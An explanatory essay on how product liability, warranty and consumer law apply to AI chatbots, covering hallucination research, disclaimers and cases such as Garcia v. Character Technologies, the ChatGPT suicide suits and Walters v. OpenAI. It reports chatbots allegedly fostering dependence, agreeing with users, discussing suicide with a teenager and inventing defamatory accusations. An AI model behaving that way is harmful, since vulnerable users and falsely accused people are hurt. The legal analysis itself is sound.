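States disagree about which products qualify. According to Brodie, in *Products Liability*, the California Supreme Court exempted all prescription drugs from strict liability for their design in *Brown v. Superior Court* (1988). Ohio's Supreme Court chose to decide case by case and found that a whooping cough vaccine qualified. In a separate opinion in *White v. Wyeth Laboratories, Inc* (1988), Douglas, one of the Ohio judges, accepted this approach but disagreed about that vaccine. In *Generic Product Risks*, the legal scholar Joseph Page finds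 comment k too ambiguous to be of much use in deciding who should pay for risks that come from a product's design or nature.

An AI company might argue that hallucinations, the false statements that a language model presents as fact, are unavoidable in the same way. The argument has some force, since no developer can build a chatbot that never makes mistakes. But developers can often reduce mistakes, as Google did in its AI Overviews by moving to a newer model, and they can make a chatbot decline questions about doses. Alternatives also matter, because someone unsure about a dose can read the leaflet or call a pharmacist, while someone bitten by a rabid dog has no good substitute for the vaccine. A doctor can also weigh the risk of a prescription drug for a patient, but chatbot users usually have nobody to do that for them.

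### The European test

The European Union has had common rules on product liability since 1985 and updated them in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*. The 1985 directive uses one test for defects in manufacturing, design and warnings. A product is defective when it does not provide "the safety which a person is entitled to expect", taking into account all the circumstances, including how the maker presents the product, how people could reasonably be expected to use it and when it went on sale. A better model that comes out later does not by itself make the old one defective.

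The word "entitled" makes this test different from a survey of what people actually expect. A patient who wrongly believes that a drug has no side effects isn't entitled to that much safety, and users who have grown used to dangerous errors may be entitled to more safety than they expect.

European courts have sometimes been stricter than comment k. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), the English High Court ruled that donated blood infected with hepatitis C was defective, even though doctors knew that some blood carried the virus and at first had no test to find it. The court held that the public had not been told of the risk and was entitled to expect clean blood. In *Wilkes v DePuy* (2016), the High Court criticised this approach and allowed judges to consider whether the maker could have avoided the risk.

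A high failure rate can make even a working product legally defective. In a 2015 case about pacemakers and implanted defibrillators made by Boston Scientific, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that if devices in a production series had a significantly higher risk of failure than normal, every device in the series could count as defective, so a patient did not have to wait for his own to fail. The judges stressed how vulnerable such patients are, so the ruling may not extend to products that nobody's life depends on.

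### What a buyer can demand when nobody is hurt

Warranty law covers products that don't work, such as a kettle that doesn't boil. Like strict liability, it does not require the buyer to prove carelessness. The consumer expectations test grew partly out of the idea in warranty law that offering a product for sale implies it will do its job safely.

Nearly every US state has adopted the sales rules of the Uniform Commercial Code, which require a merchant's goods to be fit for their ordinary purposes. If the seller knows that the buyer has a particular purpose and is relying on the seller's judgement, the goods must be fit for that purpose too. Britain's Consumer Rights Act 2015 has a similar rule on fitness and also requires satisfactory quality, meaning what a reasonable person would consider satisfactory given the description, the price and other relevant circumstances. Quality includes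 durability and freedom from minor defects. Neither law sets a maximum failure rate, so a cheap kettle may wear out sooner than an expensive one without the seller being in breach.

The legal remedies for faulty goods give the seller some room for failure. A British consumer can return faulty goods for a full refund within 30 days. After that, the seller normally gets one chance to repair or replace them before the buyer can demand a refund or a lower price. The EU's 2019 directive on the sale of goods also puts repair or replacement first, and makes sellers responsible for at least two years for faults present on delivery. American buyers often have less protection, because most states let a seller exclude the implied warranties by selling goods "as is", which a British shop cannot do when it sells to consumers.

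Few people would sue over a faulty kettle, so warranty law works mainly because shops accept returns. Traynor observed in 1944 that manufacturers were keeping consumers' trust through better inspection, replacements and refunds. Returns probably do more than lawsuits to keep the failure rates of cheap goods low, since the seller loses money on each one and learns that something is wrong.

### One faulty kettle

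Suppose a woman in California buys a $40 kettle that fails to boil one time in ten because of a loose contact in its switch. The failures waste her time but hurt nobody, so she has no product liability claim. She does have a warranty claim, because a kettle that so often fails to boil is not fit for its ordinary purpose. Unless the shop validly excluded the warranty, she should be able to get a repair, a replacement or her $40 back.

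Now suppose the loose contact overheats and melts the handle, and boiling water spills over her arm and her laptop. Her treatment costs $3,000 and the laptop $1,000. If other kettles of the same model have sound contacts, hers has a manufacturing defect. She must show that the contact was loose when the kettle left the factory, but she needn't show that anyone was careless. She can recover the $4,000, plus compensation for her pain, even if only one kettle in a million has the fault. She usually has to claim the $40 price of the kettle under the warranty.

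If every kettle of that model has the same weak contact, she would claim a design defect. People boil water every day and know that a kettle shouldn't melt in normal use, so a judge would probably allow the consumer expectations test. The maker then couldn't argue that a better contact would have cost too much. If a toddler had switched on the empty kettle, Harcourt's case suggests she might need the risk-benefit test instead, and the result could depend on the price of a safer switch.

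Suppose a café owns the kettle and loses $800 of business on a morning when it won't boil. The café has no product liability claim, however bad the design, because the loss is purely economic. It can claim against the seller for breach of warranty, unless the contract excludes lost profits, as commercial contracts often do. A firm that loses $800 because a chatbot gave it the wrong tax deadline has suffered the same kind of loss, and would normally have to look to its contract first too.

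## Why has software answered for fewer of its failures, and does AI too?

Software makers have paid for few of their products' failures because most of those failures cost people only money, and the makers' contracts leave such losses with the customer. AI companies have the same protection for most wrong answers, but it is much weaker when someone gets hurt. Since 2025, American courts have heard claims that chatbots are defective products, and the European Union will treat software as a product from 9 December 2026.

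### How contracts limited what software makers owe

Someone who buys a kettle owns it and usually has a contract only with the shop. Software companies instead license their programs, so the customer pays for permission to use a copy on the company's terms. Companies wanted licences mainly to prevent copying, but a licence also gives them a direct contract with every user. They use it to disclaim the implied warranties that come with ordinary goods and to cap what they will pay if the program fails, often at the program's price.

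When companies began running programs on their own servers, customers no longer received even a copy, which made it easier to describe software as a service. American law implies a warranty of quality when a merchant sells goods, but a service provider usually owes only reasonable care. Strict liability also applies to products and not to services. According to The Dispatch, an American magazine, software applications have historically counted as services.

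Courts often applied sales law to boxed programs, but they let makers contract out of it. In *M.A. Mortenson Co. v. Timberline Software* (2000), a bug in Timberline's bidding software made a construction company's bid for a Seattle hospital project $1.95 million too low. Timberline already knew about the bug and had sent a corrected version to some other customers. The Washington Supreme Court still enforced a licence term that limited Timberline's liability to the price of the program.

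A customer could try to get around the contract by suing for negligence, but the rule against tort claims for pure economic loss usually prevents this. Courts defend the rule by arguing that businesses can divide such risks by contract and that makers would otherwise face unlimited claims. A faulty program can cost millions of people money on the same day, far more people than an exploding bottle could injure.

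### The mushroom guide

People physically injured by bad information faced a different obstacle. Wilhelm Winter and Cynthia Zheng relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which wild mushrooms were safe to eat, and became so ill that both needed liver transplants. They sued the book's American publisher, but the Ninth Circuit ruled against them in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). The judges reasoned that strict liability is meant for tangible things, and nothing was wrong with the book's paper or binding. They feared that some authors and publishers would stop sharing ideas if they had to pay for every harmful error, however careful they had been. The judges also rejected the negligence claim because they found that the publisher had no duty to check the book's accuracy.

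The judges contrasted the book with aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools, much like a compass. They suggested that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might also be treated as a product.

Manufacturers have also long been liable for software inside physical goods, as Tesla was in the Miami verdict over Autopilot. Much of software's light liability therefore comes from the kind of harm it does. A faulty spreadsheet rarely injures anyone, and a kettle maker wouldn't owe compensation in tort either if a kettle merely failed to boil. The clearest legal difference between the two products is that the buyer can usually return a faulty kettle.

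### Selling first and fixing later

Software makers also have less reason than kettle makers to find faults before they sell. Suppose a company can release a program now or test it for three more months, and the delay would cost it $5 million in sales. The tests would find a bug that would otherwise cost a million customers $10 each. If the company releases now, it can write a correction, or patch, for $200,000 and send it to every customer for almost nothing. It will release now, even though its customers lose $10 million.

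A kettle maker with a similar fault might have to recall a million kettles at $20 each. To avoid that $20 million bill, it would do the tests first, even if it owed its customers nothing for their trouble. The software company would do the tests first only if the law or the market made it pay the customers' $10 million. *Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2006) modelled this trade-off and found that cheap patches give a company reason to release a buggier program early, especially in a large market. Early release isn't always bad for customers, because they get the program sooner.

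AI companies release early under the same incentives, but they can't patch as precisely. A programmer can often trace a bug to a few lines of code and fix them, but a hallucination can't be traced that way, and retraining a model to correct one kind of error may introduce others. Switching to a better model reduces errors without eliminating them, and it doesn't help a user who has already acted on a wrong answer.

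### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update to its Falcon software that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Delta Air Lines claimed that it cancelled 7,000 flights over five days, affecting about 1.3 million people, and lost more than $500 million, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Delta sued CrowdStrike in October 2024, alleging breach of contract, gross negligence and deceptive business practices, among other things.

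The update was plainly bad, so the dispute between Delta and CrowdStrike was about who should bear the loss. The contract they signed in June 2022 excluded indirect and consequential damages. CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* reports that CrowdStrike says the contract caps damages in the single-digit millions of dollars even if Delta wins. That would be at most about 2% of what Delta says it lost.

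In May 2025, Georgia state judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe decided which of Delta's claims against CrowdStrike could go ahead. Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) said that Delta could pursue much of its lawsuit, while Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* stressed what Delta had lost. Ellerbe applied the economic loss rule, reasoning that two sophisticated businesses could have written a contract that avoided it. She wrote that accepting Delta's arguments would "eviscerate" the rule.

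But Ellerbe let Delta try to prove gross negligence, a failure to take even slight care, which a contract usually can't excuse. Gizmodo quotes her as reasoning that Delta had alleged CrowdStrike would have found the error if it had tested the update on a single computer. She also allowed a claim for computer trespass, and the case moved into discovery, in which the two sides exchange evidence. She did not decide whether CrowdStrike had been grossly negligent.

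The ruling is a good guide to how much failure the law allows a software maker when its customer is another business. If CrowdStrike had tested the update reasonably well and missed the error, Delta could probably have recovered only what the contract allowed. CrowdStrike also reported a retention rate of about 97% in the quarter after the outage, so large buyers put up with a serious failure in ordinary software too.

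AI companies use similar contracts. OpenAI's terms for American users have offered ChatGPT "as is" and capped the company's liability at $100 or the fees paid over the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. Under that cap, someone who pays $20 a month and loses $3,000 by following bad tax advice could recover at most $240, and possibly nothing.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, began using Character.AI in April 2023. He used the app to talk to chatbots that played fictional characters, mostly from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, says that he became addicted to it within a couple of months. He withdrew from other activities, and his schoolwork suffered. He killed himself in February 2024, moments after exchanging messages with one of the chatbots.

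Garcia sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google. She alleged that the app was defectively designed and that the company had failed to warn of its dangers, been negligent and deceived users. The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing mainly that the chatbots' output was speech protected by the First Amendment to the US Constitution and that the app was a service rather than a product.

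In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the case proceed. At that stage she had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, so she ruled only on whether they would amount to a legal claim.

On speech, Conway accepted that the company could invoke its users' right to receive information, but she was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. The defendants had compared chatbots with video games and social media, which courts protect. Conway thought they had not explained why words strung together by a language model are expressive. She drew on a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had asked whether a human makes an expressive choice when a platform's owners leave a decision to an AI tool. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the American free-speech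 group FIRE, criticises Conway's First Amendment analysis as cursory.

To decide whether Character.AI was a product, Conway looked at earlier cases. Courts had refused to treat the video game Mortal Kombat and the role-playing game Dungeons & Dragons as products when families blamed the games' ideas for a killing and a suicide. But a Florida court had treated the Lyft app as a product when a man claimed that its design had distracted the driver who hit him. Conway made the same distinction, treating Character.AI as a product for claims about defects in the app but not for claims about "ideas or expressions within the app".

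| Garcia's complaint | Side of the line |
|---|---|
| The app did not check users' ages | Design |
| Users could not filter out indecent material | Design |
| The app gave users no way to report problems | Design |
| The chatbots used human mannerisms, such as stuttering | Design |
| Chatbots had sexual conversations with Sewell | Content |
| Chatbots made remarks about suicide | Content |

Defects in a chatbot's design are hard to separate from the ideas it expresses. Conway acknowledged that the conversations themselves might have done the harm, but reasoned that they were possible only because of the alleged design defects. A good lawyer could probably make that argument about almost any harmful output, since a chatbot's design determines everything it produces. If other courts accept the reasoning, the exception for ideas may protect AI companies much less than it protects publishers.

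The decision could also affect companies that supply AI models to others. Garcia alleged that Google had helped build Character.AI's model and knew of its dangers, and Conway kept Google in the case. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025), a post on Eric Goldman's technology law blog, raised the possibility that the same reasoning applies to any company that provides a model for somebody else's app.

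The case never reached a jury because Character Technologies and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. Conway's order therefore remains one trial judge's decision, which other courts may follow or ignore. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* expected claimants' lawyers to keep arguing that software is a product, and they have.

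### Is a wrong answer a defect or speech?

The chatbot's makers intended the features that Garcia complained about, such as its stutter, so these were not errors in the usual sense. To see how the law might treat a plain wrong answer, suppose a man photographs a mushroom and asks a chatbot whether he can eat it. The chatbot answers that it is safe, he eats it, and it destroys his liver.

He might call this a manufacturing defect, like the one bad soda bottle. Language models generate text partly at random, so perhaps 999 other people who sent the same photograph would have received a correct warning. But that randomness is part of the chatbot's design, so a court would more likely ask whether the design was defective. His lawyers could argue that the company should have made the chatbot refuse to identify mushrooms for eating, which would have cost little.

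The company would reply that its chatbot had only conveyed information, like the mushroom guide. Conway's line seems to favour the company, because a false sentence about a mushroom is content. The passage about compasses in Winter favours the man, because he gave the chatbot a photograph and it calculated a result, so he was using it as an instrument. Liability would not have discouraged an author from expressing an opinion, since no author had one about his mushroom. The compass seems to me a better comparison than the book, at least for a factual question about a particular object, but courts have not settled the matter.

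A Florida pastor's suit against OpenAI may test the argument. According to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, he alleges that ChatGPT gave him inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, and that he put off seeking care until he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the lungs. He is complaining about the answers themselves, so his suit is closer to a claim about the failure rate than Garcia's was.

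### The cases against ChatGPT

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Their claims include strict liability and negligence for defective design and failure to warn (MLex, *Artificial Intelligence*). In February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy ordered that their case and 11 others be managed together (*ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, San Francisco Superior Court, 2026). OpenAI supported the move, and the Raines opposed it.

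The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) notes that five of the eight suits in the original consolidation request concerned the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. The claimants' lawyers blamed features such as ChatGPT's memory for intimate details, its imitation of empathy, and its tendency to agree with users. They hardly mentioned factual errors, probably because they knew that courts distinguish a product's design from the ideas it conveys.

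By 1 December 2026 the group had grown to 33 lawsuits, now before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would exempt it from strict liability. If the court agrees, the families would have to rely on their negligence claims.

OpenAI also disputes that it must protect people whom its users harm. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company asked a federal court to dismiss a woman's claim that ChatGPT had encouraged the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI said it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone.

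State lawsuits against OpenAI avoid most of these questions. Florida sued in June 2026, and Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on 14 October. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that the October suits rely on consumer protection law, which forbids companies to deceive customers. A state suing under such a law has to show that OpenAI misled people, but it generally doesn't have to show that ChatGPT is a product or that a particular answer injured a particular person.

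The main allegation is that OpenAI called ChatGPT safe when it knew of dangers, especially to children. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) also reports a claim that OpenAI falsely presented the chatbot as "trustworthy and reliable". The harms in the complaints include poor tax advice, which causes pure economic loss. Product liability does not cover such losses, and a user could hardly recover them under OpenAI's terms. If the states win on the reliability claim, an AI company could be liable for ordinary errors because it understated how often they happen.

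Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states want civil penalties, damages and court orders to change how ChatGPT works. OpenAI replied that no system is perfect and that it has built protections for teenagers (Stanciuc, *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’*, 2026). Saying that no system is perfect would be a better answer to a complaint about the error rate than to one about false advertising.

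No court has tested these allegations yet, but the states have had a recent success. Levy notes that Meta agreed in August 2026 to an $18 billion settlement over harm to children on its social networks, after nearly every state had brought claims. A company can therefore pay a great deal without any court deciding whether its software is a product. California brought a separate suit in November over the conduct of OpenAI's agents.

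### Software as a product in Europe

American courts are arguing about whether software is a product, but the European Union has settled the question by legislation. Directive 2024/2853, which replaces the 1985 product liability directive, defines software as a product. Its preamble specifically includes AI systems, whether installed on a device or used over the internet. The main exception is free and open-source software that developers supply outside a commercial activity.

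The directive keeps the old test, the safety that a person is entitled to expect, but adds circumstances that matter for AI, such as a product's ability to keep learning after release. People can claim for death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. They can also claim for damaged property, unless they used it only for work, and for lost or corrupted data, unless they used the data even partly for work. For example, a man whose faulty AI software wiped his family photographs could claim the cost of recovering them, but a company that lost its customer list could not.

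An injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, which is difficult when the evidence is inside a company's model. The directive lets courts order the company to disclose relevant evidence. A court must presume that the product was defective in any of three situations:

- The company fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product broke mandatory safety rules that were meant to prevent the kind of harm the person suffered.
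- An obvious malfunction in normal use caused the damage.

When a case is so technically complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the person only has to show that the product was likely defective or that the defect likely caused the damage. The company can rebut all these presumptions.

The directive also weakens software makers' protections in two other ways. A company cannot use a contract to exclude its liability to an injured person. It also can no longer avoid liability by showing that a defect appeared after the sale, if the cause was an update or the lack of a safety update that it could have supplied. This gives companies a legal reason to fix dangerous faults after the sale.

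The directive does not cover pure economic loss, so a consumer who misses a tax deadline because of a chatbot cannot use it to claim compensation. Even for injuries, its effect on wrong answers is uncertain, because under its preamble, information is also not a product. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on that point in 2021, under the old directive. An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to treat rheumatic pain by applying grated horseradish for two to five hours, when it meant minutes. A reader left it on for about three hours and had a toxic reaction. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the advice was separate from the printed newspaper.

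A chatbot that told a user to leave horseradish on for three hours would do the same harm as the newspaper column, in much the same words. Its maker would cite the newspaper case. The user would argue that the newspaper merely carried a columnist's mistake, whereas the chatbot produced the mistake itself, and that producing answers is its purpose. The user's argument seems stronger, because otherwise the directive would cover AI systems but exclude much of what the most popular ones do, though European courts will have to decide.

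The EU's new product liability rules may take some time to have an effect, because they apply only to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive, which did not mention software, still governs older products. The delay will matter less for AI than for household goods such as kettles, because companies replace their AI models often and the new directive's preamble treats a substantially modified product as a new one from the date of the change.

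### What a subscriber can demand

European consumers also have rights when software is of poor quality but injures nobody. Directive 2019/770, which has applied since 2022, covers digital content and services, so it almost certainly covers chatbots. The directive applies whether the consumer provides money or personal data that the company uses for its own purposes. The product must match its description and perform as consumers can reasonably expect of products of its type. If it doesn't, the company must fix it, and if that fails the consumer can pay less or end the contract.

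The words "of its type" make this a relative standard, so the law can address an unusually bad product but does little about a failure rate that the whole industry shares. If every chatbot gets about one answer in ten wrong, a subscriber has a weak case against hers for doing the same. She would have a better case if hers were wrong three times as often as its rivals, or if the company had advertised a lower error rate than it delivered.

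A company can sell a product below the normal standard only if it tells the consumer which specific feature falls short and the consumer separately agrees to it. A line of small print under every AI answer would probably not meet these conditions.

Britain's Consumer Rights Act 2015 has a separate chapter on digital content, which must be of satisfactory quality and fit for its purpose. According to the government's explanatory notes, complex software usually has some bugs on release, so a reasonable person might not expect it to be free from minor defects. British law thus tolerates minor defects in software that it would not tolerate in a new kettle, and it gives buyers weaker remedies when software is faulty.

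| Right of a British consumer | Kettle | Paid-for app | Free app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return it for a full refund within 30 days | Yes | No | No |
| Demand a repair or replacement | Yes | Yes | No |
| Get money back if the repair fails | Yes | Yes | No |
| Claim for damage that it does to a computer | Yes | Yes | Only if reasonable care would have prevented it |

A chatbot subscription may not belong in the column for paid-for apps, because a court might treat it as a service. The company would then owe only reasonable care and skill. A careful company can still run a chatbot that makes mistakes, so the subscriber would find it harder to complain about any one mistake.

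Even a subscriber with a good claim has little reason to bring it. If a chatbot costs £20 a month and a court finds it was worth a quarter less than she paid, her refund for a year would be £60. She could in principle also claim for losses caused by a bad answer, but she would have to prove that the answer breached the contract and that it was reasonable to rely on it. Someone who uses the free version in Britain has no right to satisfactory quality.

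## Does warning that AI can be wrong lower the standard it must meet?

AI companies warn users that their products make mistakes. Such warnings helped OpenAI defeat a defamation claim in 2025, but the user in that case had doubted the answer and the claimant had lost nothing. Other courts have given warnings less weight. Some also argue that mistakes are inherent in the technology, but a model can decline to answer when its confidence is low, which weakens that argument.

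### Why language models make things up

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next word or part of a word. It calculates a probability for each candidate from the text so far, then picks one, usually with some randomness. It learns these probabilities from a vast collection of text, in a stage called pretraining. Developers then train the resulting "base model" further to give helpful answers.

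In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, trace many hallucinations to facts that a model has no good way of learning. People often blame the method of producing text word by word, but a model that gives the right word a probability of 99.999% will rarely get it wrong, and human speakers also produce one word at a time.

Their main example is birthdays. No pattern connects people's names with their birthdays, so a model can learn only the dates in its training data. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates.

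Kalai and colleagues' proof starts from the idea that producing true statements is at least as hard as recognising them. A language model can be used as a true-or-false classifier by counting a statement as true when the model gives it more than a certain probability. They show that the model's rate of false statements must be at least about twice this classifier's error rate. If nothing in the training text distinguishes a true birthday from a false one, both the classifier and the model will do badly.

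For facts like birthdays, the proof gives a minimum error rate:

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

*N* is the number of times the training text mentions somebody's birthday, and *s* is the share of those mentions that are the only mention of that person's birthday. The share matters because if many birthdays appear only once, many others probably never appear at all. The term *δ* measures the model's miscalibration, or how far its probabilities are from the true frequencies. If *N* is a billion, *s* is 20%, and *δ* is zero, the model will almost certainly get at least 19% of birthday questions wrong.

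### A model can decline to answer

That minimum applies to base models, which pretraining tends to make well calibrated, but not to every product a company could build from them. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know". This system would never hallucinate, but few people would pay for it.

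A company has many options between that system and one that answers everything. Suppose a model is given 100 questions and can accurately estimate its chance of answering each one correctly. That chance is 98% for 50 of the questions, 80% for 30 and 25% for 20. The table shows how many answers it gets wrong under three policies, and its score on a test that gives one point for each correct answer and none for "I don't know".

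| When the model answers | Answers given | Wrong answers | Score with no penalty for errors | Score if an error loses 1 point | Score if an error loses 9 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 100 | 22 | 78 | 56 | −120 |
| Only if more than 50% sure | 80 | 7 | 73 | 66 | 10 |
| Only if more than 90% sure | 50 | 1 | 49 | 48 | 40 |

The same model's failure rate is therefore 22%, 9% or 2% of its answers, depending on when its maker lets it answer. At the 2% rate, users get no answer to half their questions.

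Most tests reward the first policy. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the other gave only partial credit. Developers who want a high score therefore have reason to train their models to guess. The researchers suggest telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold *t*, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each error. An answer with a probability *p* of being right then has an expected score of *p* − (1 − *p*)*t*/(1 − *t*), which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. In the table, the 50% policy is best when the penalty is one point, and the 90% policy is best when it is nine points.

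This depends on the model's confidence matching how often it is right. GPT-4's base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but further training made it less so. Companies also seem to have moved towards having their chatbots answer more questions, since the ones NewsGuard tested stopped declining questions about false news claims.

Other researchers are more pessimistic. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that some baseline rate of hallucination is guaranteed, but agrees that training and grading make it worse, partly because the people who rate answers often prefer confident ones. The two positions are mostly compatible. A model that must answer every question will get some wrong, but we can't infer from this whether the minimum error rate is 20% or 0.2%.

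Better models also remove errors that once looked inherent. DeepSeek-V3 could not count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in ten attempts, while DeepSeek's R1, which reasons step by step before answering, counted letters reliably. A company can honestly say that it cannot eliminate errors, but that does not justify its product's particular error rate.

### The wording of the warnings

In May 2023, a notice under ChatGPT's text box warned that the chatbot "may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". OpenAI later shortened the notice to "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." The French company Mistral has a similar notice for its chatbot, "Le Chat may make mistakes. Please check responses", according to The Next Web's *Italy’s antitrust authority closes probes into DeepSeek, Mistral, and Nova AI*.

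The terms of service go further by making the user responsible for errors. OpenAI's terms in 2023 required users to check and revise a draft before publishing it, and to take ultimate responsibility for what they published. AI companies' terms also limit compensation, as other software makers' terms do.

The short notices are the same for every question, even though some questions are more likely to produce errors. *PhantomBench* (2026) describes a well-established finding that models are more likely to invent information about subjects that appear less often in their training text. This is a particular danger in medicine and law, which use many rare terms and where users often rely on a model because they lack expertise. Someone who asks how two uncommon drugs interact needs the warning much more than someone who asks for Einstein's birthday.

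Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, opened an investigation into DeepSeek in June 2025 for allegedly failing to warn users clearly enough that its chatbot might produce false information. According to GALA's *Transparency of information and generative artificial intelligence*, DeepSeek's terms, including the part about hallucinations, were available only in English. Reuters' *Italy closes probe into DeepSeek after commitments to warn of AI 'hallucination'* (2026) reports that the authority closed the case in January 2026 after DeepSeek made binding commitments.

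The Italian Competition Authority (2026) announced in April that it had closed similar cases against Mistral and NOVA AI, an app that gives access to several chatbots. The companies had added permanent warnings in Italian below their chat windows and agreed to tell people, before they signed up or paid, that answers might be unreliable and needed checking. The authority imposed no fines (PPC Land, *Italy forces DeepSeek, Mistral and Nova AI to warn users about hallucinations*, 2026) and did not decide whether the original warnings had broken the law.

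DeepSeek also promised to invest in reducing hallucinations, and the authority accepted that current technology cannot prevent them entirely. The authority's announcement mentions no target. Italian consumers are therefore entitled to know that a chatbot makes mistakes, but consumer law does not yet limit how many it may make.

### When a warning worked in court

The best-known ruling in favour of warnings is *Walters v. OpenAI*, which a Georgia judge, Tracie Cason, decided in May 2025. A journalist named Riehl had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT wrongly stated that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzling the foundation's money. Riehl was suspicious and found within 90 minutes that the accusation was invented. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation.

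Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial. She found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the accusation as fact. An article from the think tank AEI quotes her finding that OpenAI had given him "repeated disclaimers warning that mistaken output was a real possibility". ChatGPT had also told him it could not open the link he gave it. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) reports that Riehl admitted he had not believed the answer.

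Walters also conceded that he had suffered no actual damages. He argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT knowing that it would hallucinate, but offered no evidence of what a reasonable company would have done differently. Cason replied that this argument would make an AI company liable for every mistake "no matter the care it took", which would be strict liability rather than negligence. OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in trying to prevent such errors, and Walters called no one to dispute this.

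Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, considers the case so weak that it offers only limited lessons. He notes that if warnings alone were enough to defeat a claim, nobody could win a defamation case over a hallucination. He also worries about judging OpenAI by industry standards that it largely sets itself.

A better-prepared claimant could use the work of Kalai and colleagues, which came out four months later, to fill the gap in Walters's evidence. She could argue that a reasonable company would have trained its model to decline to answer questions about accusations it could not confirm. OpenAI might have a good answer, but it would have to discuss its design choices and could not rely on the fact that all language models make mistakes.

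OpenAI had made a stronger version of that general point. According to Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI*, the company suggested that ChatGPT's outputs can never really be factual assertions because they are "probabilistic". This seems wrong to me. A sentence accusing a man of embezzlement is a factual claim however the software generated it, and readers can't see the probabilities.

### Later cases against Google

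Google has tried the same defence. According to a January 2026 Law360 report, it told a federal judge in Illinois that, given its disclaimers, ordinary users would not believe AI Overviews conveyed facts. The argument is awkward because Google puts those Overviews above its search results.

In July 2026, a Delaware court declined to dismiss a case against Google on the basis of the company's disclaimers. Robert Starbuck, a filmmaker and activist, alleges that Google's AI tools falsely stated that he had been accused of sexual assault, had a criminal record and had taken part in the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021. In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Adams of the Superior Court refused to rely on the disclaimers before the two sides had exchanged evidence, because she did not know their exact wording, how prominent they were or whether the people who asked about Starbuck had seen them.

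She also distinguished the case from *Walters*. Delaware law does not require Starbuck to prove that readers believed the statements. He says he complained to Google about false statements from 2023 onwards, and that its lawyers received two letters before the statements he is suing over appeared. Knowing that a product keeps making false accusations against a particular man is different from knowing that it sometimes makes mistakes. The judge had to assume that Starbuck's allegations were true, so the disclaimers may still help Google later.

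One of those allegations is that Google's AI generated a statement that it had given false information about Starbuck to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that he was asking the court to believe an AI that, by his own account, routinely produced false statements. The judge replied that this particular statement might have been true.

In Germany, the Munich Regional Court I (2026) went further in May, ruling that a company generally remains responsible for a false statement even if readers could disprove it by further research. Two Munich publishers had found that Google's AI Overviews associated them with scams and subscription traps, apparently by confusing them with other companies. None of the linked pages connected the publishers to those companies. Google argued that users know they should not blindly trust AI and can check the links. The court compared the Overview to a newspaper headline,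 which can defame someone even if the article inside tells the truth.

The Munich judges added that an Overview would be much less useful if everyone treated it as unreliable and checked every link. This is a serious problem for the defence that users should verify everything. An AI summary is valuable mainly because it saves people from reading the sources, so users who always followed the warning would lose most of the benefit.

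The court ordered Google not to repeat most of the statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. It noted in its judgment (Landgericht München I, 2026) that such an order does not require fault, so the publishers did not have to prove negligence, which Walters had trouble doing. The Overviews they complained about contained no hint that they might be unreliable, and the court might have treated Overviews with a prominent warning differently. Google planned to appeal (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*).

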